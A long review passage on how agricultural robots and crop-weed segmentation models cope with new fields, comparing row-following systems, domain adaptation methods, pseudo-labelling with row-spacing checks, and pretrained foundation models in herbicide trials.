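The cover-crop robots could sometimes recover from hitting a plant without a person's help. The software detected the crash, reversed the robot and let it try again. This recovery mode builds on the framework in *CropNav* (Gasparino, Higuti and colleagues, 2024), which also switches between sensors when satellite positioning fails.

Recovery lets the robot correct many errors that would otherwise require someone to walk into the maize and straighten it, though it doesn't improve the robot's vision. Reversing probably helps most when the cause is momentary, such as a bump or a leaf across the lens, because a gap in the row will still be there on the second attempt. It is unclear how much of the 767 m average came from recovery, because the collision counts for CropFollow++ come from other fields.

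*CROW* (Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2025) describes a laser-based system that had no recovery module and was trained entirely on artificial scans, made by scattering points around pairs of lines. The system had no collisions in ten simulated runs, but 20 in six runs along real 115 m maize rows in Illinois, or one every 34.5 m. *CROW* attributes the collisions to weeds and other clutter missing from the simulator, because the two runs with the fewest weeds had only one collision in total. It suggests adding a recovery module like CropNav's.

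A robot that reacts only after a crash may already be damaged or stuck. Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, therefore tried to predict failures, using 4.1 km of driving data from maize fields. Their network combines the camera image, the laser scan and a drawing of the planned path. It outputs the probability of failure at each of the next ten points on that path, which cover about 2 m. The training labels required no extra work, because the robot's log already recorded when a person had taken over. Slipping through a gap into the next lane also counts as a failure, even if the robot doesn't collide with anything.

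A useful warning system also has to ignore harmless leaves, or the robot would keep stopping. *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023) presents a network that learns to detect when something is blocking a sensor. The network then uses a summary of what came before, which helps it distinguish a leaf brushing past from an obstruction that will stop the robot.

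### Late-season trials in 2026

In the most recent comparison, *LeCropFollow* (June 2026) tested CropFollow++, CROW and a new system, also called LeCropFollow, on 74.6 m runs through a Brazilian maize field late in the season. After every collision, the researchers put the robot back in the middle of the lane by hand. Over 12 runs each, CropFollow++ averaged 5.3 collisions per run, CROW 6.5 and LeCropFollow 5.1.

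All three rates are far worse than those in the earlier reports:

| System | Trial, with year of publication | Average distance | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CropFollow | Late-season maize, 2021 | 532 m | Crash, followed by human help |
| CropFollow | Late-season fields with blocked views, 2024 | 58 m | Collision |
| CropFollow++ | Late-season fields with blocked views, 2024 | 146 m | Collision |
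| CropFollow++ | Cover-crop sowing, 2024 | 767 m | Human help, with automatic recovery switched on |
| CropFollow++ | Brazil, 2026 | 14 m | Collision |
| CROW | Illinois, 2025 | 34.5 m | Collision |
| CROW | Brazil, 2026 | 11 m | Collision |
| LeCropFollow | Brazil, 2026 | 15 m | Collision |

CropFollow++ collided about ten times as often per metre in Brazil as in the 2024 comparison, even though the team had tuned its controller to the new conditions. They blame rough ground and dense leaves, and note that earlier trials typically used flatter, more uniform fields. The move to another country may also have contributed, since the original CropFollow images came from Illinois and Indiana. But CROW, which had never trained on a real field, also did three times worse than in Illinois. That is consistent with the field itself being harder.

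In one case, a large change in the field's appearance made little difference. LeCropFollow made another 12 runs after the harvest, when only bare soil and leftover stalks remained, and averaged 4.8 collisions, compared with 5.1 in the earlier runs. The difference was not statistically significant, though 12 runs per stage could miss a moderate effect.

### Crossing a gap

The systems differed much more when plants were missing. The team ran each system 15 times past an 8.7 m gap on the left side of a row, counting a run as a success if the robot had no collisions. CropFollow++ succeeded once, CROW 8 times and LeCropFollow 14 times. CROW could often keep going by following the row that remained within the laser's range.

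LeCropFollow and CropFollow++ use the same trained network to produce their heatmaps, so the difference must come from the later steps. Each heatmap has one small, sharp peak in an intact lane, but in a gap the values spread over a wide area because no location is clearly right. Suppose one heatmap has 90% of the probability in a single cell, while another has 3% there and the rest scattered. If that cell has the highest value in both, CropFollow++ extracts the same point from each. The path calculation doesn't receive the spread, which would have revealed the uncertainty. As the highest cell jumps from picture to picture, the controller follows it and steers the robot into a row.

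CropFollow++ does have its confidence measure for detecting blocked views, but this wasn't enough to get it past the gap.

LeCropFollow instead passes all 13,440 heatmap values, along with the previous steering command, to a second network that compresses them into a description of the situation. Another learned model predicts how that description would change under different commands. At each step, the planner uses this model to test 256 short sequences of commands. It scores each sequence for steady progress, smooth driving and avoiding collisions, and adds an estimate of how well the robot would do afterwards. It then averages the 48 best sequences, carries out only the first command and plans again from the next picture. In the gap, the robot made small corrections and drove nearly straight until the row resumed.

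The planner learned to do this in a simulator with rows of plain cylinders, most of them green, instead of plants. Cylinders were well outside the heatmap network's training data, so its heatmaps were often more blurred than in real maize. The planner learned to drive with this poor information, as the team intended, and then needed no further training for the field.

Keeping the whole heatmap was not enough by itself in ablations, which are tests with part of a system removed or cut back. Without the planner, LeCropFollow's steering network still received the full heatmap but did worse in the gap than every other version or system. When the planner could look only one step ahead, the results were close to those of CropFollow++. A robot has to look further ahead to evaluate a path that continues past the missing plants.

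The results fit the explanation that CropFollow++ fails because it discards uncertainty. But no reported version gave the same planner only the three points, so the results don't separate that effect from the benefit of better planning.

The team also assigned a cause to every collision. They attributed 29 of LeCropFollow's collisions to misread images or blocked views, compared with 70 of CropFollow++'s. The rest had physical causes, such as bumps, fallen stalks, bad starting positions and steering commands that the robot couldn't carry out. LeCropFollow had 61 collisions in its 12 main runs, so at least 32 of them had physical causes. This helps explain why LeCropFollow did so much better in the gap but hardly any better over whole rows. The team suggests adding a controller that responds to how the robot actually moves, since rough ground often turned it off course.

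All the 2026 trials took place in one plantation with straight rows, and all the gap runs crossed the same gap. The planner's design assumes that gaps are short. The trials didn't include a much longer gap or one with plants missing on both sides, either of which would remove the cues LeCropFollow used to cross.

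## Can a model adapt to a new field without new labels?

LeCropFollow crossed a gap in a maize row without retraining because its planner made better use of uncertain visual information. A more common remedy is to change the vision model. Labelled images from the new field would help, but someone has to outline every plant by hand while the weeds keep growing. Unlabelled images take almost no extra work, since the robot collects them as it drives.

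Domain adaptation combines labelled images from a source field with unlabelled images from the target field. In test-time adaptation, the robot adapts the model itself during deployment. Domain generalisation is more ambitious because it prepares a model for new fields without any images from them.

Simple colour correction solves part of the problem. Gogoll and colleagues took each colour channel of each image, subtracted its mean, divided by its standard deviation and stretched the contrast. Doing this to both source and target images made dim and bright fields look more similar. Across eight moves between fields, crops and cameras, the correction raised the average intersection over union for crop, weed and soil from 29% to 51%. Networks trained on labels from the target fields averaged 75%, so the correction closed nearly half of the gap.

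### Repainting the source images

Image translation repaints the source images in the style of the target field. A network called a generator turns a photograph from Bonn into one that looks as if it came from Stuttgart. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the repainted images from real Stuttgart photographs, and the two train against each other. The plants should stay where they were, so a new segmentation model can train on the repainted images with the original Bonn labels.

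However, this training does not force the generator to keep the plants where they were. An image in which soil has replaced a small weed can still pass the discriminator, and a model trained on that image with the original label will learn to classify soil as a weed. CycleGAN, a widely used translation method, adds a second generator that translates the image back, and penalises any difference from the original. Gogoll's team found that CycleGAN still lost small weeds, so they added two segmentation networks, one for each field, and penalised the generators whenever a pixel's class changed in translation.

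With this check, the score for the move from Bonn to Stuttgart rose from 24% to 72%. Colour correction reached 65% and plain CycleGAN 61%. A network trained on Stuttgart labels scored 84%.

The gain looks larger than it would for a competent model because Gogoll's unadapted network scored only 24%. Soil fills about 98% of the pixels in the Bonn and Stuttgart images of Lottes and colleagues, and a network that labeled every pixel in such images as soil would score about 33%. Gogoll's network started below that, so almost any correction would have helped.

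Magistri, Weyler and colleagues (2023), in *From one field to another*, repeated several of these moves with a different segmentation network and a simpler translator. Their method compares small patches instead of translating each image back. Each repainted patch has to resemble the original patch in the same place more than it resembles patches from elsewhere. The generator also has to segment the source image correctly, which discourages it from painting soil over plants.

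| Move | No adaptation | Repainted images | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn to Stuttgart, beet, ground robot | 53.9% | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| Stuttgart to Bonn, beet, ground robot | 69.0% | 72.6% | 85.5% |
| Bonn to Zurich, beet, drone | 46.0% | 69.1% | 88.5% |
| Zurich to Bonn, beet, drone | 74.4% | 66.5% | 82.5% |
| Beet in Bonn to sunflower in Ancona, two robots | 32.0% | 63.3% | 81.1% |
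| Sunflower in Ancona to beet in Bonn, two robots | 53.3% | 52.2% | 88.7% |

For Bonn to Stuttgart, the adapted score is almost the same as in 2020, but the gain from adaptation fell from 48 points to 19 because the unadapted network was much better. A large gain may therefore reflect a weak starting model, so the score before adaptation is worth checking.

Magistri's team tried five methods to adapt the Zurich drone model to Bonn, and all five scored below the unadapted model. They suspect the drone collections were too small, with 715 images in total compared with 2,813 for the ground robots. The sunflower collection was smaller still, at 83 images. After the move from sunflower to beet, fewer than one in ten of the pixels that every method marked as weed were weed.

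Without the part of the method that protects the labels, the score for adapting from Stuttgart to Bonn fell from 72.6% to 52.7%, below the unadapted network's 69.0%.

### Hiding the field from a second network

Adversarial training changes the features rather than the images. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an image before assigning a label. A discriminator learns to predict from the features which field the image came from. The main network learns to label plants while producing features that make this prediction impossible. If the features carry no trace of the field, a rule learned in one field may work in the other.

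Each network has its own loss, which it tries to make small. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image comes from the source field. Leaving out averages over images, the losses are:

discriminator: −ln D(source) − ln(1 − D(target))

main network: labelling error on source images − λ ln D(target)

The main network's loss has two parts. The first keeps the features useful for recognising plants, and the second trains the network to make the discriminator mistake target images for source images. The second part is −ln D, where D is the probability the discriminator gives that a target image is a source image. It falls from 2.3 when D is 0.1 to 0.69 when D is 0.5, where the discriminator can only guess. The weight λ sets how much the second part counts relative to the first.

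*Overcoming field variability* (Ilyas, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptation without new labels on five bean fields in South Korea. The labelled data were 1,893 images of the source field, taken with handheld cameras. Each of the four target fields had between 79 and 202 images, taken from a moving platform. The method used two discriminators at different depths of the network and a loss term that rewards confident predictions on target images. With the same network and augmentation, adaptation raised the average score on the target fields from 65.8% to 73.5%. Training with target labels gave 80.4%, so adaptation closed about half the gap. The gain ranged from under 4 points in one field to 14 in another.

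Their best adapted model scored 78.9%, but it used a larger network, and the comparison includes no unadapted version of that network. Much of the improvement also came from augmentation, the random changes that Ilyas's team gradually introduced to the source images during training. Judging by the scores for individual fields, augmentation alone raised the unadapted network's average from 55.8% to 65.8%, more than adversarial training added afterwards.

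Making the features from two fields indistinguishable is also the wrong goal in principle whenever there is label shift, meaning that the proportion of weeds differs between the fields. A farmer who controls weeds well causes this shift. Suppose half the plants in the source field are weeds, but only a tenth in the target field. If the features become indistinguishable, a model that labels the source field perfectly will also call half the target plants weeds, so at least 40% of the target plants will have the wrong label.

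In *From Web Data to Real Fields*, Tzouras, Nalpantidis and Güldenring (2024) tested a wider shift, from 690 iNaturalist pictures of broad-leaved dock, a common pasture weed, to 119 pictures that a robot took on three farms near Copenhagen. Their module, MAAD, places one discriminator early in the network, where the features describe edges and textures, and another late, where they describe whole plants. An attention layer gives more weight to informative parts of the image. Between the features and each discriminator, another layer reverses the training signal, which trains the features to make the discriminator less accurate.

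MAAD raised mean average precision for leaves from 64.4% to 71.9%. CycleGAN reached 75.6%, higher than the 74.2% of a model trained on very few labelled robot images. MAAD did best at locating stems and veins. Scores varied by 2 or 3 points between repeated runs, so the ranking on leaves is not very reliable.

In *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images*, Schrag, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks trained on images from a ground robot in Denmark could recognise dock in drone images of Swiss meadows. They cut the images into tiles about half a metre wide, and the networks classified each tile as containing dock or not. Both sets of images showed about the same detail per pixel, but the drone photographed different meadows in different seasons, looking straight down from 12 m. ResNets, a long-established family of networks, reached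 a median F1 of only 0.15 to 0.2 across the flights, even after full training on the Danish images.

Schrag's team then applied moment matching, which serves the same purpose as a discriminator but compares the features directly. It penalises differences between the fields in each feature's average and the average of its square. This raised the median F1 to about 0.36. A version that treated each Danish site and date as a separate source and compared several classifiers reached about 0.45. But DINOv3, a large pretrained model, reached 0.81 after training on the Danish images alone, with no adaptation to the drone images.

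The median also doesn't show how much the adapted ResNet's performance varied between flights. On one flight, 98% of the tiles it flagged contained dock. On another, it found 93% of the dock tiles, but only 2% of the tiles it flagged contained dock, so a sprayer following that map would treat 49 clean tiles for every infested one.

### Learning from its own guesses

The third approach uses pseudo-labels. The model labels the target images itself, keeps the labels it is most confident about and trains on them as if a person had drawn them. This works if those labels are mostly right, because the model then trains on correctly labelled plants in the new soil and light.

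A model that trains on its own confident predictions gets worse if those predictions are wrong. Suppose it is 95% confident that a large thistle is a beet. With a threshold of 90%, the thistle enters the training set as a beet. Retraining raises the model's confidence in that label, and in the same label for similar thistles it had rated at 80%, so these enter in the next round. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, because the model makes these errors with high confidence.

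Lottes and colleagues documented this kind of collapse in one of their older methods. A visual classifier made the first guesses, and a second classifier used them to learn how the crop was arranged in rows. When they moved the method from Bonn to Stuttgart, the first guesses were wrong, so the second classifier learned the wrong pattern and F1 was only 0.48. When the same method started with 100 labelled images from Stuttgart, F1 reached 0.92.

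Huang and Bais, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Weed Segmentation Using Greedy Pseudo-labelling*, try to detect when a model is mislabelling one class as another by counting pixels. Their method ranks the pixels in each class by confidence and keeps a fixed share, from 10% to 50%. It retrains the model with each share and checks how much the number of pixels in each class has changed. A large change suggests mislabelling, so the method chooses the share with the smallest change by its measure, or 10% when larger shares look risky.

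The method was tested on maize and beans from one French research site, with models moved between two robots and between 2019 and 2021. It raised the average score from 73.1% to 80.5%, compared with 85.1% for models trained on labels from the new conditions. An older self-training method, CBST, averaged 41.3% and scored below the unadapted model in all eight moves.

The pixel count can't reveal errors that the adapted model shares with the original, because the method compares the count with the original model's own predictions. If the original model mistakes half the weeds for crop, an adapted model that repeats the mistake will look stable. The method therefore still needs good initial predictions from the original model. On the transfer where the unadapted model was weakest, at 46.5%, the method reached 73.4%, while simply swapping part of the images' frequency content, which carries much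 of their style, reached 80.6%.

### Preparing for fields not yet seen

All these methods first need images from the target field. In *Towards Domain Generalization in Crop and Weed Segmentation for Precision Farming Robots*, Weyler, Läbe and colleagues (2023) instead trained one model for many fields. They used 379 hand-labelled drone images from a beet field in Bonn. They added 2,386 unlabelled images from other beet fields and 979 from uncultivated land, but none from the two test fields.

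Software labelled some of the pixels in the added images. In a beet field, it identified green pixels by their hue and found the line that passed through the most of them. It then labelled the green pixels near that line as crop. On uncultivated land, it labelled all green pixels as weed. It left doubtful pixels unlabelled. A weed growing in the row would be wrongly labelled as crop, but most green pixels there belong to beets.

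The team also recoloured the Bonn images. They adjusted the average of each colour channel, and how the channels vary together, to match an image from another field, then blended the result with the original in random proportions. Unlike a generator, this method can't erase a plant, because it applies the same formula to every pixel.

The model scored 79% in Zurich and 78% in Stuttgart, compared with 47% and 62% for ordinary training. In Bonn, it scored 90%, 2 points below ordinary training. The full gain required both automatic labels and recolouring. Ordinary training averaged 67% over the three fields. The automatic labels alone raised the average to 68%, recolouring alone raised it to 75%, and the two together raised it to 82%.

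AugMix, a much simpler method, came close in Zurich with a score of 77%. It blends several random distortions of the Bonn images and needs no images from other fields. It scored only 67% in Stuttgart, where the ground robot's images showed three times as much detail as the drone's. None of Weyler's added images came from the Stuttgart field, but some showed plants at that apparent size, which probably explains much of the difference.

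### Planting patterns

Weyler's software used the rows to label training images. Lottes and colleagues had earlier designed a recognition model to use the regular spacing of row crops, because that spacing persists when soil, light and leaf shape change.

One network needs no images from the target field and no retraining. It takes the current picture and four earlier ones, chosen so that they don't overlap and together show a strip of the row. One branch processes each picture separately, while another processes all five together and can learn how far apart the crop plants stand. The last layers combine the outputs of both branches.

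| Trained on Bonn, 2016; tested on | F1, single pictures | F1, five pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Bonn, 2017 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The pattern also helped within one field as the beets grew. In the same experiment, the single-picture network found only 45.5% of the weeds after ten days, while the version with five pictures found 92.4%.

To check that the network had learned the spacing, the team drew artificial fields in which every plant was a blob of the same size, so that colour and shape could not distinguish crops from weeds. The network given five pictures still reached an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.47 for the one given single pictures. It also found 84% of the weeds within the crop row, so it had learned the distance between plants as well as the position of the row.

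This only works where the crop has a pattern. A meadow with dock has none, and barley sown among the beets, as in the fields around Valthermond, might confuse the model.

### AdaCropFollow: checking guesses against the row spacing

AdaCropFollow combines planting geometry with pseudo-labels to adapt a robot that drives between rows. Like CropFollow++, it predicts the vanishing point, the left point and the right point in each image. Sivakumar and colleagues trained it on 6,733 labelled images of early-season maize. They then adapted it separately to three late-season maize environments and an orchard, using 1,000 unlabelled images from each, or less than a minute of driving.

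The model combines a small decoder with DINOv3, which was pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images and turns the picture into features. DINOv3's parameters, about 21 million, stay frozen during adaptation, and only the decoder's, about 700,000, change. This reduces computation on the robot and probably also limits the damage from bad pseudo-labels.

An image becomes training material only if the model's prediction passes four tests:

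1. The model's confidence in the vanishing point is at least 0.5.
2. The vanishing point lies near the expected height in the picture, after a correction for the robot's tilt.
3. The left and right points lie where they could be if the robot is somewhere in the lane.
4. The distance between them is between 75% and 125% of what the known row spacing implies.

The fourth test follows from the geometry of a camera. Objects on the ground look smaller the further away they are, but the strip of ground at the bottom edge of the picture is always at the same distance from a level camera. The rows should therefore always be the same number of pixels apart there:

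pixels between rows = row spacing × pixels from the image centre to the bottom edge / camera height

The images are 224 pixels high, so there are 112 pixels below the centre. If the camera is 0.3 m above the ground and the rows are 0.75 m apart, the rows should be 0.75 × 112 / 0.3 = 280 pixels apart in the image, and predictions from 210 to 350 pixels pass. If the model mistakes the next row over for the right-hand row, the distance doubles to 560 pixels and the image fails, regardless of the model's confidence.

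The software then corrects the predictions that pass. For example, a level robot pointing straight down the lane might take a picture 320 pixels wide, in which the model puts the left point at pixel 20 and the right point at pixel 320. The points are 300 pixels apart but should be 280 apart. The left point implies that the robot is 50% of the way across the lane from the left row, while the right point implies 43%. The software averages these to 46% and moves the points to where they belong for that position, pixels 30 and 310. The model therefore trains on a better answer than the one it gave, which ordinary pseudo-labels don't provide.

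The software goes through all 1,000 images five times, retraining the model after each round. Images that failed at first can pass later, once the model has improved.

Sivakumar's team labelled 100 pictures from another stretch of each drive to measure the errors. They compared AdaCropFollow with versions of two general methods. TENT accepts an image if the model is confident about all three points. MixMatch also checks whether the model gives matching answers for a picture and its mirror image. The table shows the average error in the robot's position, as a share of the lane's width:

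| Target | CropFollow++, not adapted | TENT | MixMatch | AdaCropFollow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize 1 | 26.3% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 8.0% |
| Maize 2 | 17.9% | 13.3% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Maize 3 | 23.2% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Orchard | 45.2% | 12.8% | 5.4% | 8.7% |

In a 0.75 m lane, AdaCropFollow's errors in maize were 4 to 6 cm, with about 15 cm of clearance on each side. MixMatch did better in the orchard, where the ground stood out from the trees. All three adapted models had similar heading errors, averaging 1.4° to 2.5°, compared with 3.3° to 10.6° for CropFollow++. All three rely mainly on confidence to assess the vanishing point, so the row spacing adds little there.

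CropFollow++ uses an older network than AdaCropFollow, so the first and last columns differ in more than adaptation. In a separate test, the team adapted a model built on the older kind of network in the same way. In maize, DINOv3's errors in locating the three points were only 10% to 28% lower than that model's, so adaptation seems to account for most of the improvement there. In the orchard, DINOv3's errors were more than 90% lower, presumably because the older network's initial predictions were too inaccurate to learn from.

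The robot's onboard computer took 312 seconds to adapt the model. Unless the robot waited, it would drive about 280 m with the old model in that time at 0.9 m/s. Fewer images might be enough, since 200 were enough in three of the four places and 400 in the other.

The team tested the adapted model only on stored images, not in closed-loop driving, where the model steers the robot and its errors affect what the camera sees next. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that smaller errors in heading and position should directly improve driving, because the controller uses exactly these two numbers. That is plausible, but the original CropFollow showed that a less accurate model can drive a row equally well, and better vision wouldn't prevent collisions that have physical causes.

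Gaps in the rows are likely to remain a problem too. The tests select pictures in which the model already finds two rows in roughly the right place. A picture with a missing row will usually either fail or pass because the model predicted a row that isn't there, and either way the model learns little about gaps. The geometry is also wrong for curved rows on uneven slopes, or if someone enters the wrong row spacing. If the spacing is set to 0.5 m for these rows, for example, the software calculates 187 pixels and rejects every correct prediction of 280.

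### When adaptation makes things worse

Adaptation tends to help most when the unadapted model is failing, and to harm models that already work. Huang and Bais tested five earlier methods on their four moves between years, where the unadapted models scored from 63.5% to 84.3%. The adapted model did worse than the unadapted one in 18 of the 20 cases. The translation method from Gogoll's team cut the score for maize from 76.9% to 36.2% when the model moved from 2019 to 2021. The proportions of crop, weed and soil had changed along with the plants' growth stage, and translation can't correct for that. Four of the five methods raised the score above 73% on the move between robots where the unadapted model scored only 46.5%.

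Adapting a model to one field can also make it worse in others. When Weyler's team used Gogoll's method to adapt a Bonn model to Stuttgart, its score in Bonn fell from 92% to 49%, and it scored slightly lower in Stuttgart than the unadapted model. A contractor whose robot visits several farms should therefore keep the original model and adapt a copy of it for each farm, instead of adapting the last farm's version.

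All the adaptation methods assume that the target field holds the same classes as the source. Repainted images carry the old labels, so they can't teach a model about a new species, and pseudo-labels can only name classes on the old list. Schrag's team saw this over the Swiss meadows, where their models often mistook large-leaved dandelions, which were rare in the Danish images, for dock. Most of the models also classed at least part of a parked car as dock. Adaptation also can't detect a change in what the farmer wants. A model trained in a potato field will keep treating potatoes as the crop in a beet field, however well it adapts to the soil.

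The hardest practical question is whether to trust the adapted model, because nobody can measure its accuracy without labels. Magistri's team scored how closely the repainted images resembled real ones and found no connection with how well the resulting model segmented plants. Even research on unlabelled adaptation often relies on labels to choose between models. Tzouras and colleagues chose the weight λ by testing on labelled robot images. With one discriminator, precision for leaves was 69% at the best weight and 61% at another. Schrag's team avoided using such labels by choosing their models on Danish images only. A farm company could label a small sample from the new field and compare the old and adapted models on it before either one sprays, though it could also use some of those labels for training.

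## Do larger pretrained models and more varied data remove the problem?

DINOv3, trained only on Danish images, recognised dock in the Swiss meadows better than any of the smaller networks that Schrag's team adapted to the drone photographs. If this result holds more widely, adapting models to each field may become unnecessary as pretrained models improve and training data cover more farms.

### The BASF herbicide trials

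The chemical company BASF tests herbicides on small field plots, where staff usually estimate by eye how much ground each species covers and how badly the herbicide has damaged it. In *Mitigating Domain Drift in Multi Species Segmentation with DINOv2* (2025, last revised April 2026), Picon, Eguskiza and colleagues from BASF and the Spanish research centre Tecnalia trained networks to make these estimates from photographs. The networks label every pixel with a species and a type of damage.

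Their main collection has 2,449 photographs of three crops and 11 weeds, taken in Germany and Spain from 2018 to 2020. They put all photographs of a plot in either the training set or the test set, so the same plants couldn't appear in both. They then tested the networks on 105 photographs taken in 2023 with a different phone and camera in Germany, Spain and the United States. The last test used 201 images from drones flying 6 m above plots in the same three countries.

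Each network has a backbone, which turns an image into features, and decoders, which turn the features into labels. The older network, DeepLabV3, is convolutional, and the team trained its backbone further on the plant images. The newer one uses DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3 and a foundation model, meaning a large model pretrained on broad data and reusable for many tasks. The team kept its backbone frozen, as in AdaCropFollow, and trained only the decoders on the plant images.

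| Test images | Species F1, older network | Species F1, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back plots, 2019 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Phone and camera, 2023 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Drones, late 2023 and 2024 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

DINOv2's score fell by 0.10 on the new seasons and cameras, while the older network's fell by 0.29. On the drone images, DINOv2's score fell by 0.43 and the older network's by 0.40, though the older network's score could not have fallen much further. DINOv2 still scored far higher on the drone images, but only because it had started far ahead.

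The 2023 score is uncertain because it is based on only 105 images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.87, though that is still well above the older network's. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two networks have different decoders and only one had a frozen backbone.

The results differed widely by country. In 2023, DINOv2 scored 0.81 in Spain, 0.61 in Germany and 0.43 in the United States. At least 1,881 of the 2,449 original photographs came from Spain, and none came from the United States. The drone image scores followed the same order, at 0.50, 0.32 and 0.25. Nobody trained a comparison model on American images, so some of the gap may come from harder pictures.

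The overall score of 0.77 does not show this weakness because it pools the pixels from all three countries before scoring each species, so each species' score mostly reflects the country where that species is common. The 0.43 is more relevant to a buyer in Nebraska.

### Crops, weeds and damage

The averages also hide a large difference between crops and weeds. Each species counts equally in them, along with a class for soil and dead plants. Averaging the species scores separately for the three crops (maize, soybean and sunflower) and for the weeds gives:

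| Test images | DINOv2, crops | DINOv2, weeds in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back plots, 2019 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Phone and camera, 2023 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Drones, late 2023 and 2024 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The model could still recognise the crops from a drone, but it mostly failed to identify the weeds. This result is fairly encouraging for a machine that spares the crop and removes everything else green, but poor for a herbicide trial, which has to measure the effect on each weed.

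Most of the lowest weed scores came from false alarms. The model found 75% of the redroot pigweed pixels in the drone images, but fewer than 10% of its redroot pigweed labels were correct. For jungle rice, a grass weed, it found 69% of the pixels, but only about one in a thousand of its labels was correct. Label shift probably explains part of this, because precision falls when a species is rare.

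DINOv2's advantage on herbicide damage nearly disappeared in the 2023 test. On the 2019 plots, its F1 for damage classes was 0.64, compared with 0.42 for the older network. On the 2023 photographs, the scores were 0.40 and 0.35, with overlapping confidence intervals. The 0.40 overstates performance on damage because the average includes healthy leaves and soil, which are easy to recognize. Bleaching, dead tissue and early symptoms, the three types of damage scored in both tests, averaged 0.44 in 2019 and 0.18 in 2023. The F1 for curled leaves, which no weed in the training images had, was 0.05.

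Picon and colleagues point out that the criteria for labelling damage are subjective and have changed over time. If annotators in 2023 distinguished early damage from healthy leaves differently, that is concept shift, which better features can't correct.

### Falling back on broader groups

A model that can't tell two grass weeds apart may still know that the plant is a grass. Picon's team use this through hierarchical inference, which works on the network's output and needs no retraining. The software adds up the species probabilities at each pixel to get a probability for every genus, family, order and class:

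P(group) = sum of P(member) over all members of the group

It then starts with the broadest groups and follows the most probable branch down to a species. Suppose the network gives one pixel these probabilities: redroot pigweed 0.34, barnyard grass 0.28, jungle rice 0.22, green foxtail 0.10 and soil 0.06.

1. Vegetation has 0.94 and soil 0.06, so the pixel is vegetation.
2. The three grasses have 0.28 + 0.22 + 0.10 = 0.60 and the broadleaved plants 0.34, so it is a grass.
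3. Barnyard grass and jungle rice belong to the genus *Echinochloa*, which has 0.50. Green foxtail belongs to *Setaria*, which has 0.10. The software chooses *Echinochloa*.
4. Within that genus, barnyard grass has the higher probability, 0.28.

Because the network divided its confidence in "grass" among three similar species, the simpler method of taking the most probable species would have chosen pigweed, which isn't a grass.

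On the drone images, the scores rose steadily as the groups became broader:

| Level | F1, older network | F1, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Genus | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Family | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Order | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Class (grass or broadleaved) | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Vegetation or soil | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Part of the rise is automatic, because each step leaves fewer groups to confuse. DINOv2 was much better at telling plants from one another, but the last row shows that it was no better at telling plants from soil. By this measure, a machine that sprays every green plant on bare ground would gain nothing from DINOv2.

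Confusion between plants and soil doesn't explain most of the low species score on drone images, though Picon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to it and may be right about the number of wrong pixels. When they left out the class for soil and dead plants, species F1 rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. F1 for telling grasses from broadleaved plants rose from 0.88 to 0.99, so the confusion does explain most of the errors there.

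A broader label is more useful in some crops than in others. In a soybean field, knowing that a weed is a grass is enough to choose a herbicide that kills grasses. In a maize field it isn't enough, because maize is also a grass, and a weeder that identified plants only by family couldn't tell the crop from barnyard grass.

The team suggest that the model could give a broader label whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, it would label the pixel in the example as *Echinochloa* without naming the species. They haven't tested this. The scores above come from labelling every pixel at one fixed level, so they don't show whether a threshold would select the right level for each pixel.

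### What more data buys

Picon's team recommend training on images from every region where the system will run and every type of camera it will use. *Improved generalization of a plant-detection model for precision weed control* (2023), a study from Wageningen, reports that the variety of images matters more than their number. It used 25 datasets that differed in region, soil, cultivation, weeds, light and camera quality. The detector's generalisation error averaged 0.06 in mean average precision, a small loss compared with most of those described earlier.

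When the researchers drew the same number of training images from more datasets, the detector generalised better. Adding more images from the same datasets helped further, but only if they showed something new. The CropFollow team had found the same with maize rows. A company that can afford to label 1,000 images should therefore probably take 50 in each of 20 fields rather than 500 in each of two.

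Varied training data still didn't prepare the detector for conditions that none of the datasets covered. For those conditions, the Wageningen researchers trained it further on labelled images from the new field. As few as 25 images could restore the lost performance, depending on how much the field differed from the training data.

That is a modest amount of work, and it avoids the risk of wrong pseudo-labels. But someone has to notice that the field is different and label the pictures while the weeds are still small enough to treat. A weed that appears in one picture out of a hundred will probably be missing from a sample of 25.

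A company can therefore fill the gap in its data for an unfamiliar region or viewpoint once it has images from there. The American and drone results suggest that, until then, a large pretrained model will reduce the performance loss but not eliminate it.

### Pretraining on plants

General image collections contain few plants. *FoMo4Wheat* reports that plants make up about 5% of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that developers have long used to pretrain networks. Several groups have therefore pretrained models on farm images instead.

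*On Domain-Specific Pre-Training for Effective Semantic Perception in Agricultural Robotics* (Roggiolani, Magistri and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. The team used 18,000 unlabelled field images from Italy, Germany and Switzerland to train a network to produce matching features for two distorted versions of the same picture, then trained it to outline leaves. With 74 labelled images, it reached an average precision of 42.5%, compared with 29.5% after pretraining on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. With 746 labelled images, the scores were 64.4% and 59.7%. When the task was to separate crops, weeds and soil, the difference disappeared once there were enough labels, so the main benefit of pretraining on plants was that it reduced labelling work.

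*FoMo4Wheat* worked on a much larger scale, continuing DINOv2's pretraining on 2.5 million wheat images from 30 sites in ten countries. It then froze the backbone and compared it with the original DINOv2, using the same added layers for each task.

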